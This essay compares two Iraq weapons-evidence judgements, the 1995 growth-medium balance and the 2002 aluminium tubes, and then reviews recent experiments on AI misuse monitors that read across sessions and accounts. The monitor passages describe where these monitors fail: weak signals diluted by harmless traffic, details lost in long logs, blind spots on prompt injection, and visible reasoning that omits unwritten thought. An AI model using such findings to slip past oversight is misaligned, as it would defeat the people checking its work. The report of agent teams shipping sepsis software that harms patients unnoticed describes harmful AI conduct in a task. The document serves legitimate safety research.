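We can't calculate a detection rate from these three misses because we don't know how many programmes there were in total. We know about these three because somebody eventually exposed them, and a programme that stayed hidden would not appear in any inquiry. Governments may also have stopped other programmes early and kept quiet about how they did it.

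Chance also played a large part in exposing these programmes. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and a Soviet scientist defected. Without these events, the Iraqi and Soviet programmes might have stayed hidden for much longer. Pakistan's was the only programme that suspicious purchases did much to reveal while it was under way.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators start with the purchases that turned out to matter, but a licensing official in the 1980s saw them among thousands of others. The published records rarely show how many harmless buyers placed similar orders, so we cannot tell from them how many false alarms a more suspicious official would have raised.

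## Two judgements about Iraq, one right and one wrong

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and outsiders spent the next twelve years judging whether it had. Two of their judgements began with purchases that had an ordinary explanation. In 1995 UN inspectors correctly concluded that Iraq had probably made biological weapons, partly because it had bought more nutrients for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, chiefly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes. Both groups' reasoning is now public in unusual detail.

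### The missing growth medium

The UN Special Commission was responsible for finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. Iraq was supposed to declare everything for the inspectors to check. In a very short biological declaration, Iraq admitted to a military research programme that had employed ten people, produced ten basic papers and closed in 1990.

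For several years the inspectors gave biology less attention than missiles and chemical weapons, which Iraq had declared and they could start destroying. The chronology CBW Events describes a spring 1994 inspection report that concluded the commission already knew all there was to know about Iraq's biological work. The commission reviewed its evidence again that autumn anyway. According to FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a chronology drawn from UN reports, it also attempted a material balance for equipment and growth medium as part of this review.

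Laboratories grow microorganisms in growth medium, a mixture of nutrients. Hospitals use it to identify infections, and a biological weapons programme needs it in bulk. According to a United Nations report of April 1995, an Iraqi state import office bought nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, but UN inspectors found only about 22 tonnes in storage, so 17 were missing. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which summarizes a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, puts the imports at 42 tonnes and the missing amount at 20. The higher figure may include purchases from 1989 and 1990, which the UN report mentions without giving quantities, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

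Iraq said the import office had bought the medium for hospitals. In Kraatz-Wadsack's account, Iraq claimed the hospitals had used the missing part. In the UN report, Iraq claimed that it had sent that part to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed it there after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork.

The inspectors could check this explanation by comparing the amount of medium ordered with the amount hospitals use. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 purchase would have lasted more than 190 years, and the missing 17 tonnes more than 80, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

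The types of medium did not match hospital use either. The import office had bought large amounts of a few kinds, which did not include the ones hospitals use most but did suit bacteria that Iraq admitted having studied for military purposes. The drums held 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the inspectors learned that it had bought more in the following two years. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying small amounts through its own import office. It ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the other office had bought more than two tonnes of them.

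The story about the riots also had problems. Iraq said it had sent none of this medium to hospitals in areas without riots, such as Baghdad, so there was no surviving hospital stock to inspect. Nobody had resupplied the hospitals that had supposedly lost theirs, although tonnes of the same medium were still in storage. Iraq also handed over delivery documents that it later admitted had been "recreated".

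The large amounts and the large drums together prove little more than either alone, because anyone buying for industrial use would order both. These facts would also fit a big vaccine factory, but they do show that the hospital explanation was false and that Iraq had gone to some trouble to support it.

### Al Hakam

The inspectors also suspected that the medium had gone to Al Hakam, a large plant Iraq had built in the desert. Iraq said it had only ever meant to make animal feed from protein-rich microorganisms there. Fermenters can be used to make such feed, so the inspectors looked for features that a feed producer would not need.

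The inspectors found several such features. The original design included expensive protection against toxic or infectious material, such as a sophisticated air-filtering system in a building for animals. Iraq replied that the filters would stop animal diseases from spreading. But a potential supplier reported that Iraq had ordered a similar system for a laboratory building. Iraq denied this, and when the inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, officials said they had lost that page. These features were much more useful than the fermenters for telling a weapons plant from a feed plant, because feed producers rarely have a reason to pay for them.

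The plant's history was odd too. Iraq claimed it was meant to be one of the largest of its kind in the world, yet could produce no public announcement of it. No foreign contractor had visited. Iraq had also given a false destination for a fermenter on an end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer tells an exporting country where an item will go.

In April 1995 the inspectors told the Security Council there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought these materials for biological weapons and used some of them. Later accounts sound more certain. The FAS chronology, quoting a UN report from 1996, says the inspectors had reached an "unequivocal conclusion" before they confronted Iraq in February 1995. The April wording is probably the better guide to what they could show at the time.

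On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that Iraq still denied putting them into weapons. It dropped that denial on 17 August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had long overseen its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed that it had filled bombs and missile warheads.

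Iraq made its first admission five weeks before the general defected, so his defection cannot explain it. The inspectors' evidence probably explains it in part, but Iraq also wanted UN sanctions to end. Its deputy prime minister had offered to discuss biology if the inspectors first reported good progress on missiles and chemical weapons.

The inspectors also doubted the new account. They strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its production and consumption figures to explain the missing medium. They had already published the size of the gap, so Iraq knew how much medium it had to explain.

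Few overseers could have gathered this evidence. The inspectors could arrive without notice, install cameras, demand records and question staff. They interviewed more than 50 Iraqis after the 1994 review, and by October 1995 they were monitoring 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Former suppliers told them what Iraq had bought, according to a 2003 United Nations report. Iraq had accepted all this after a military defeat and under sanctions. UNMOVIC, the commission's successor, remarks in *Observations and Lessons Learned* that the power to go anywhere at any time is unlikely to be a model for future inspections. Even with that power, the inspectors took four years to get Iraq's first admission.

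### The aluminium tubes

The inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998. In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003), Iraq ordered 60,000 tubes from a Chinese factory through a trading company in Jordan. The factory shipped about 2,000 before the Chinese government asked it to stop, and the Jordanian authorities seized those.

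Such tubes were dual use in an unusual sense, because both likely uses were military. They could form the spinning part of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, or the body of a small artillery rocket. Rockets of that size were conventional weapons, which Iraq was allowed to have.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. Most of them judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They called the tubes "compelling evidence". The 2005 presidential commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, sets out who believed what.

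| Body | Likely use of the tubes | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Centrifuges | Yes |
| Department of Energy | Rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Rockets | No compelling case |
| IAEA | Rockets | No evidence found by March 2003 |

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned its scientists. It found that Iraq had not tried to restore its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets.

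The presidential commission attributes this more to poor analysis than to a lack of intelligence. The tubes were made of the same material as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, and had exactly the same dimensions. The Energy Department had circulated a detailed description of that rocket's tubes in August 2001. But the Army's intelligence centre for conventional weapons, whose opinion carried great weight, advised that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. Levi (2004) points out in *Technical Difficulties* that the centre had instead compared the tubes with two American rockets, which were quite different.

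A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency turned the idea down in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Much of the debate was about whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge. All the agencies agreed that they could, though the Energy Department thought them poorly suited to it. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the order would be if the tubes were for rockets. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten secret centrifuge programmes would order tubes like these, and that nine in ten programmes to build this particular rocket would. The order would then be compatible with a centrifuge programme, but it would multiply the odds of a rocket programme relative to a centrifuge programme by nine.

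Several other supposed signs of a nuclear purpose were no stronger. The estimate treated the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of how much Iraq wanted the tubes, but an American manufacturer had quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube with less exacting specifications. Iraq had also bought the tubes in secret, but UN sanctions made it illegal to import such tubes this way for any purpose, so Iraq had the same reason for secrecy whether it was building rockets or centrifuges.

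The buyers lied as well. When the supplier asked about the end use, the Jordanian trading company said that the tubes were for car parts, and a Canadian firm sent a letter to confirm it. Albright rang the man who had signed the letter and found that he owned the trading company. Iraq had also falsified paperwork for Al Hakam, where it was hiding a biological weapons plant. A false end-use statement is good evidence that the buyer has something to hide, but it provides little evidence of what the buyer is hiding.

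Some of the agencies' reasoning left Iraq with no way to clear itself. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the Army's centre called this "a poorly disguised cover story", and the CIA took a similar view. The presidential commission said that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether or not it was true, so analysts should have given the statement very little weight either way. They should have given a great deal of weight to the tubes' match with the rockets Iraq had declared, because that match was far more likely if the statement was true.

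The rocket explanation did have weak points. Iraq had asked for more exact manufacturing than its earlier rockets had needed, and shortly before the war it was accepting cruder tubes made in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucracy and fear, saying that engineers under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets had tightened the specifications without working out what was wrong. The Energy Department similarly told the Senate Intelligence Committee that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy a design. An honest analyst could therefore have doubted the rocket explanation in 2002, but the centrifuge explanation left more discrepancies to explain away.

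### How the agencies treated disagreement

Each of roughly ten agencies had one vote on the estimate. Albright reports that outside experts complained that agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those with some. A standing scientific committee on nuclear intelligence existed for such questions, but a US official told Albright it had never evaluated the tubes.

The CIA also kept its main critics out of some of the testing. The Senate Intelligence Committee asked the agency's centrifuge expert why the Energy Department was not involved in one analysis. Levi quotes the expert's reply that the CIA had paid for the work and was "trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

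The estimate recorded the dissents, and the presidential commission found that the CIA had told senior policymakers about the disagreement, but the public heard much less about it. In September 2002 the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs". According to Albright, officials spoke as if nobody disagreed until his institute revealed that well-qualified analysts did.

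Whether politics affected the votes is still in dispute. The presidential commission found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate committee reached the same conclusion, but that three of its Democratic members thought officials had applied pressure through public statements and repeated requests to revise judgements. An Energy Department analyst told the presidential commission that nobody had pressured the department, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

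That remark may help to explain why the department, whose experts were right about the tubes, still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. It relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites, and a report that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Niger report came from forged documents, and the sources on the magnets thought they were probably for missiles. The presidential commission called the department's position flawed, and a former senior intelligence officer said it had "made sense politically but not substantively".

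The signs on this list were weak, and several could have had the same innocent cause, since a country rebuilding its conventional arms industry will also buy machine tools and employ experienced engineers. The evidence for Iraq's supposed biological weapons was even less independent. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports about mobile laboratories, all from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up.

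### Gaps in the accounts

Inspectors kept drawing up material balances after their success with the growth medium, and the later ones helped to mislead people. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons and materials, along with supporting documents. This broke the Security Council's rules and made it nearly impossible to prove afterwards that the weapons were gone.

The Special Commission's January 1999 report, sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999), listed what the commission still could not confirm. For example, it could not confirm Iraq's claim to have lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas. Inspectors had also briefly seen an Iraqi document implying that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, so the number left to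 account for might be higher. For biological weapons, the commission had no firm figures for either side of a balance and did not attempt one.

The report said that many of its totals rested on Iraq's own declarations, which the commission had not always been able to verify. But it said that if Iraq could not settle the most important questions, this would point to "more ominous explanations" for other gaps.

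A missing item may be hidden, but its owners may also have used it, destroyed it without keeping a record, or never had it because the starting figure was wrong. In 1995 the inspectors mainly wanted to know whether Iraq had ever made biological weapons, and growth medium that Iraq had used up in secret was evidence that it had. By 2002 governments wanted to know whether Iraq still had such weapons, and only a hidden stock would be evidence of that. Missing material was therefore much weaker evidence for the later claim than for the earlier one.

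A former member of the biological programme told the Iraq Survey Group that Iraq had declared about 550 kilograms of one growth medium "lost" after using it to make undeclared anthrax before 1991. If this single account is true, the missing 550 kilograms were a sign of a real weapons programme, but one that had ended years earlier. In 2003 about 2,160 kilograms of growth media were still on the list of serious unresolved issues, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group.

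Figures that do add up can be just as misleading. Iraq declared in 1992 that it had destroyed 89 missiles by itself. Three years later, the inspectors established that it had destroyed only 83. Iraq had inflated the number to hide that it was making its own missile engines.

According to the presidential commission, American analysts' starting points included Iraq's past use of chemical weapons, its history of concealment, and its failure to account for its old stockpiles. The commission considers their initial suspicion reasonable, but criticizes how it grew so strong that analysts expected proof that Iraq did not have weapons. By Kerr's account, the Senate committee similarly found that the gaps in Iraq's accounting and its dual-use purchases could reasonably lead an analyst to infer that Iraq might have chemical and biological weapons, but did not justify the estimate's flat statement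 that it "has" them.

Iraq had few means of meeting such a demand. In December 2002 it gave the UN a new declaration, but the inspectors' assessment, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, was that the biological part was essentially a rearranged version of one from 1997. Governments could read this as defiance, or as a sign that Iraq had nothing more to declare. UNMOVIC later wrote that proving a negative is in many cases "a mission impossible" for a country under inspection. It also noted that Iraq had caused much of the distrust by lying in the early years.

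Other public evidence, however, made it possible to doubt that Iraq had weapons stockpiles. The Project on Defense Alternatives argues that more than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no hidden stores of weapons, which should have increased confidence that there were none. A prewar analysis from the Washington Institute concluded that Iraq could still produce chemical and biological weapons but was unlikely to be stockpiling them. Its reasons were that such weapons were dangerous to store and that Iraq had used its chemical weapons almost as soon as it made them during its war with Iran.

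### What made the difference

The inspectors in 1995 and the agencies in 2002 could each test an innocent explanation, but such a test protects an honest buyer only if the overseer is willing to accept a pass. The hospital explanation implied a particular amount, packaging and set of types, and Iraq's purchases matched none of them. A purchase of a few hundred kilograms in small packages would have passed. The rocket explanation implied that the tubes would match Iraq's rockets, and they did, but the CIA and its allies either did not make the comparison or explained away the result.

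Access explains only part of the difference. In 1995 inspectors could count drums in a warehouse and walk through Al Hakam, while in 2001 no inspectors were in Iraq. But earlier inspectors had already recorded the facts that should have settled the question of the tubes. Renewed access did produce the right answer. IAEA inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003, about two weeks before the war began, their Director General told the Security Council that there was no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

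The two organizations also responded differently to doubt. The Special Commission reopened its biological investigation within months of a report that there was nothing left to find, while the CIA refused to look up information about a rocket.

All these differences fit what happened, but we cannot tell from two cases which of them mattered or whether they would matter elsewhere, because the cases differ in too many other ways. The UN group dealt with biology and had years to press its questions, while the other group dealt with nuclear technology and wrote its estimate in a hurry as its government prepared for war. The Special Commission's methods and access also did not guarantee a clear answer, since it produced both the successful balance of 1995 and the unresolved ones of 1999.

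Luck could also explain one right judgement and one wrong one. Someone who assumed that Iraq was always hiding a weapons programme would have been right in 1995 and wrong in 2002, without examining any evidence. Someone who always believed Iraq would have had the opposite result. The inspectors' reasoning was clearly better than either habit, but the outcomes alone do not prove it.

The presidential commission calls hindsight "an occupational hazard" for inquiries like its own, and accepts that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop work and destroy stocks. It still thinks the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew.

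These two cases are also famous because they had major consequences. A fair test of material balances would include the many that inspectors have drawn up for factories and countries that turned out to be harmless, and count how often a gap with an innocent explanation looked like evidence of wrongdoing.

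## Experiments with AI monitors that look across many steps

Researchers test AI monitors by creating harmful cases and mixing them with harmless ones. Because they know which cases are harmful, they can count every error, including false alarms, whose frequency can't be determined from historical cases. Several groups have recently used this approach to test monitors that look beyond a single step.

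### What a monitor judges

The simplest monitors assess one request or action at a time. Others assess a whole session, which is one continuous conversation or run of an agent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an account-level defence in which the company keeps a user's past requests and the model's answers, and blocks the user if evidence of misuse builds up. A monitor can also compare many accounts, since one person may have several and colleagues on one project may each have their own. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier steps, sessions or accounts and assesses it together.

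Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates the best result that any monitor could get from a single record, however capable it is:

highest possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × D

Accuracy here is the average of the share of violations the monitor blocks and the share of harmless records it approves. D, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of record look. It ranges from 0, when they look exactly alike and the monitor can only guess, which gives 50% accuracy, to 1, when they never look alike and a perfect score is possible.

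The basic argument for judging a larger unit is that adding earlier sessions or other accounts to the record can raise D but never lower it. But monitors often do much worse than the formula allows. Xu asked nine language models whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's details. In the easiest version, the assistant answered with the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 61%.

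### Rereading the conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues test a cheap monitor that rereads the conversation with each new request. Their dataset has 4,634 tasks covering question answering, image generation and work by agents, each with a version made up of harmless-looking requests. Given carefully written instructions, the monitor stopped 93% of the misuse, and the researchers call the problem "surprisingly easy". The monitor did better than two stronger-looking alternatives, including a model built to detect harmful content, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half.

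The 93% figure does not show how many harmless users the monitor would interrupt. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reused 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from the same dataset and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. It also checked whether the first alarm was well timed, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the harmful aim.

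The last column of the table covers a second kind of misuse, prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in an email or web page makes an agent do something its user did not ask for. Each figure in the column is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm well timed | Ranking score on prompt injection |
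|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 92% |
| Whole conversation | What the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | 52% |
| Whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation | The quotations | 93% | 50% | 99% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helped the monitors catch more misuse. The burden of false alarms is still high, though. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms for each harmful conversation caught.

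Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm could help an overseer stop a project before it succeeds, but many of these concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had appeared.

The monitors may have been reacting partly to alarming subjects. The researchers edited copies of the harmful conversations so that the agent refused at the point where it had originally begun to do harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

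These results come from artificial conversations. One model generated all the agents' messages and the simulated results of their actions, and another labelled the message where the harm began. When a different model relabelled 40 of the conversations, the labels matched exactly in only 67.5% of cases.

### Shortening the record

A monitor reading a long record may overlook a few important steps among hundreds of routine ones. One remedy is to summarize in layers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe this method at Anthropic as promising early research. A model first summarizes each interaction separately, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern of use.

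*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on agents that operate a computer directly. Nine models were given 52 harmful tasks, such as stealing passwords or disabling a firewall, while four monitors watched the agents work. The monitors detected 77% of the tasks on average. Two monitors used layered summaries, which improved detection by up to 13%, and the newer of the two improved more.

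This test did not measure false alarms. Tian and colleagues scored the monitors only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The monitors behind the 77% figure could also read the agent's reasoning and the user's instruction, which often stated the harmful aim openly. When they saw only the agent's actions, the average in the published results fell to about 65%. An overseer looking for a gradual build-up would rarely have an instruction that stated the aim so openly.

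Another remedy is to keep only the most informative parts of the record. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of showing many sessions to the same model. The test had 26 harmful cases and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless cases were ordinary work, and half were designed to resemble misuse. In a harder version of the test, many harmful sessions looked innocent when read separately.

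| What the model read | Harmful cases caught | Caught in the harder version | False alarms on ordinary work | False alarms on look-alike work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in one long log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of up to 50 selected items | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model did worse with the full log than with the selected memory, even though the full log contained everything in the selected memory and fitted easily within the amount of text the model could read at once. The extra information made better monitoring possible, but this monitor did not use it well.

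Reading sessions separately caused the most false alarms, probably because one flagged session was enough to flag the whole case. The harmful cases had about 24 sessions each. If a harmless project of that length had an independent 4% chance of a false alarm in each session, it would have about a 62% chance of at least one.

Azarafrooz works at a security company, used only one family of models, and presents the test as a first look at which designs are feasible. Some of the differences are only two or three cases. The look-alike column is still the most useful for judging research, since legitimate work on a dangerous subject will often resemble what an overseer fears.

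*Claw-Eval* (2026) gives further evidence that a longer record is not enough. A model that judged more than 2,000 agent records missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a system with fixed rules had caught. When the researchers also gave the model the complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The fixed rules worked because someone had already specified which actions to look for.

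### Grouping weak signals across accounts

A monitor that covers a whole company's traffic cannot reread every conversation each time a user types something. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor that reserves careful reading for a small share of requests. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
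2. Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. The system escalates a request if its own score is high, or if several moderately suspicious conversations have collected in the cluster.
4. A language model reads the collected evidence together and decides whether to allow the request.

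The system compares each new conversation with a limited number of clusters instead of with every earlier conversation, which keeps it fast. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the monitor on computer break-in exercises whose steps were spread across several accounts. They mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly from coding agents. They counted a harmful project as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The standard monitor in the table used the same language model but judged each conversation alone.

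| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmful projects caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Stateful | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85% | 4.3% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.0% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the stateful monitor caught the same share of harmful projects as the standard monitor with fewer than half as many false alarms. It also caught them about 30% earlier. In cases close to the slowest, it raised the alarm after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for the standard monitor.

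Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table does not show this directly, because the false-alarm rates at the two traffic levels differ. The narrowing is a base-rate effect. The standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so extra harmless traffic does not change the share of harmful conversations it catches or the share of harmless ones it flags. The stateful monitor judges a conversation partly by the others in its cluster, and extra traffic fills the clusters with harmless conversations.

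Suppose ten mildly suspicious conversations from one harmful project fall into a cluster, and 3% of harmless conversations on the same subject look equally suspicious. If the cluster also contains 100 harmless conversations, about three of them will look suspicious. If it contains 1,000, about 30 will, outnumbering the ten harmful ones. A collection of weak signals is then much weaker evidence of a harmful project, so the company has to miss more of these projects or accept more false alarms.

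A mixture of 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one probably still overstates how common harmful conversations are, since a large AI company may have millions of harmless conversations for every one that belongs to a dangerous project. Even in that mixture, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations.

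Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months looking for weaknesses. One weakness they found was that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause many false alarms. The researchers changed the system to remove duplicates and rank the evidence. The exercise also supported the decision to look across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but beyond a certain point a longer history within the same conversation made no difference.

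### Asking several monitors

A company can also have several monitors review the same record. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested this with three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and 50 records of agents at work. In half of the records, the agent secretly pursued a harmful aim alongside its official task. Each model rated how suspicious each record was from 0 to 10. The models then discussed the record in groups of three, one from each company, and tried to agree on a rating.

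The average of six group ratings was more accurate than the average of 18 separate ratings for 19 of the 25 harmful records, so discussion improved accuracy more than averaging alone. But the groups did not clearly beat the best single model, which was Anthropic's. Groups are useful mainly because nobody knows beforehand which model will be best at a new task.

The test could not show whether discussion reduces false alarms, because the harmless records were too easy to recognize as harmless. None had an average suspicion rating above 2.8. Harmless records that resembled sabotage might have produced a different result.

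Groups of three copies of one model gained nothing from discussion in two of the researchers' other tests, counting discs in a jar and judging scientific papers. The researchers did not try such groups on the agent records. Copies of a model probably share many of its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

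When several agents divide up a project, each may do its part correctly while none of them looks at the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

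Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who worked on separate parts of the software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five or less with the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from how the model behaves when working alone, or from how a team behaved on a different task.

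Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to search the agents' records for an explanation of the gap. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation fitted the news task less well, consistently accounting for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

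Having reviewers check each part before approving it often failed to close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Group chats helped only sometimes. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to give the whole team written safety requirements.

These results concern agents that build something rather than monitors that watch them, and all five models came from Anthropic. Other choices besides the single agent's would also be reasonable, since catching more sepsis cases usually means paying to treat more patients who do not have it. But the failure resembles the one over Iraq's purchases before 1991, when several offices each handled part of the evidence. An overseer who assigns one monitor to each agent could easily repeat the same failure.

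### Known harms and new technologies

All of these tests use cases that researchers could label as harmful or harmless. The harmful ones are mostly break-ins, data theft, sabotage and other recognizable misuse. Nobody can label examples of a dangerous technology that does not exist yet. Pramod and colleagues point out that any set of safety rules is incomplete because nobody can know every harmful aim in advance, and that test results therefore probably overstate real safety.

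The experiments also show that a monitor that works well on one known kind of misuse can fail on another. The monitor that judged what the tasks added up to was excellent on divided tasks but no better than guessing on prompt injection. Telling it to judge the agent's actions solved the problem, but only because the agent eventually did something recognizably harmful in both cases, such as sending out stolen data. The steps towards a new technology may not include any such action.

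Xu raised the monitors' average accuracy from 59% to 84% by telling them to check whether the assistant's answer was the right kind of information. Nuclear inspectors can tell a monitor what to check because they know how people enrich uranium. For a technology without a known method, an overseer would first have to work out what to check.

A comparison can sometimes make up for a missing description. Xu's models did no better than guessing when they had to infer how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different. They reached 90% when given the result of an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two. UN inspectors made a similar comparison in 1995 between Iraq's purchases of growth medium and the amount its hospitals used. An overseer could perhaps compare a routine vaccine study with ordinary examples, but original research has few such examples.

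Brown and colleagues' clustering groups conversations with similar content, and the researchers say that it works when the parts of a harmful project leave repeated, related evidence. This limits its use for detecting the development of a new technology, whose parts may have little in common. A project might need a calculation about fluids, a search for a supplier and a program to control a motor, and these could end up in three different clusters. The IAEA's acquisition paths connect dissimilar steps like these, but only because experts have worked out beforehand how the steps fit together.

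Findings about how monitors handle evidence probably transfer to research better than their detection rates do. A model that loses track of important details in a long log of office work will probably also lose track of them in a long log of laboratory work. Large amounts of harmless traffic will also weaken the evidence from a collection of vague signals, whatever the subject. Overseers therefore have reason to select evidence carefully and to test monitors on harmless work that looks suspicious, but they can't use these findings to predict a monitor's error rate on research.

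The tests themselves can also be flawed. In an earlier version of Xu's test, two leading models reviewed and approved all 40 subject areas. A simple statistical check then showed that the wrong customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have scored well without detecting any leak. Correcting this invalidated three of Xu's findings. Such a mistake would be harder to find in a test about new technologies, where experts might disagree about which projects were dangerous.

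The tests are also short. Pramod and colleagues divided tasks into three to 13 requests, and Tian and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps. By comparison, Iraq's nuclear programme went undetected for a decade. None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could tell from months of ordinary research records if the work was building towards a capability that nobody had thought to list.

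## What AI companies can see of their models' work

Researchers who test monitors know in advance which projects are harmful, but an AI company watching its customers has to investigate to learn what each project is for. The company sees real projects, though, and some last far longer than any test. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish accounts of misuse they have found, including several projects in which nearly every request looked ordinary.

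### What the records contain and what they miss

A company that runs its own model can keep several kinds of records. One is visible reasoning, the text that the model writes while working on a problem and that overseers can read.

| Record | What an overseer can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (the user's instructions) and answers | The task as the user describes it | Whether the description is true |
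| Visible reasoning | How the model approached the task | Anything the model worked out without writing it down |
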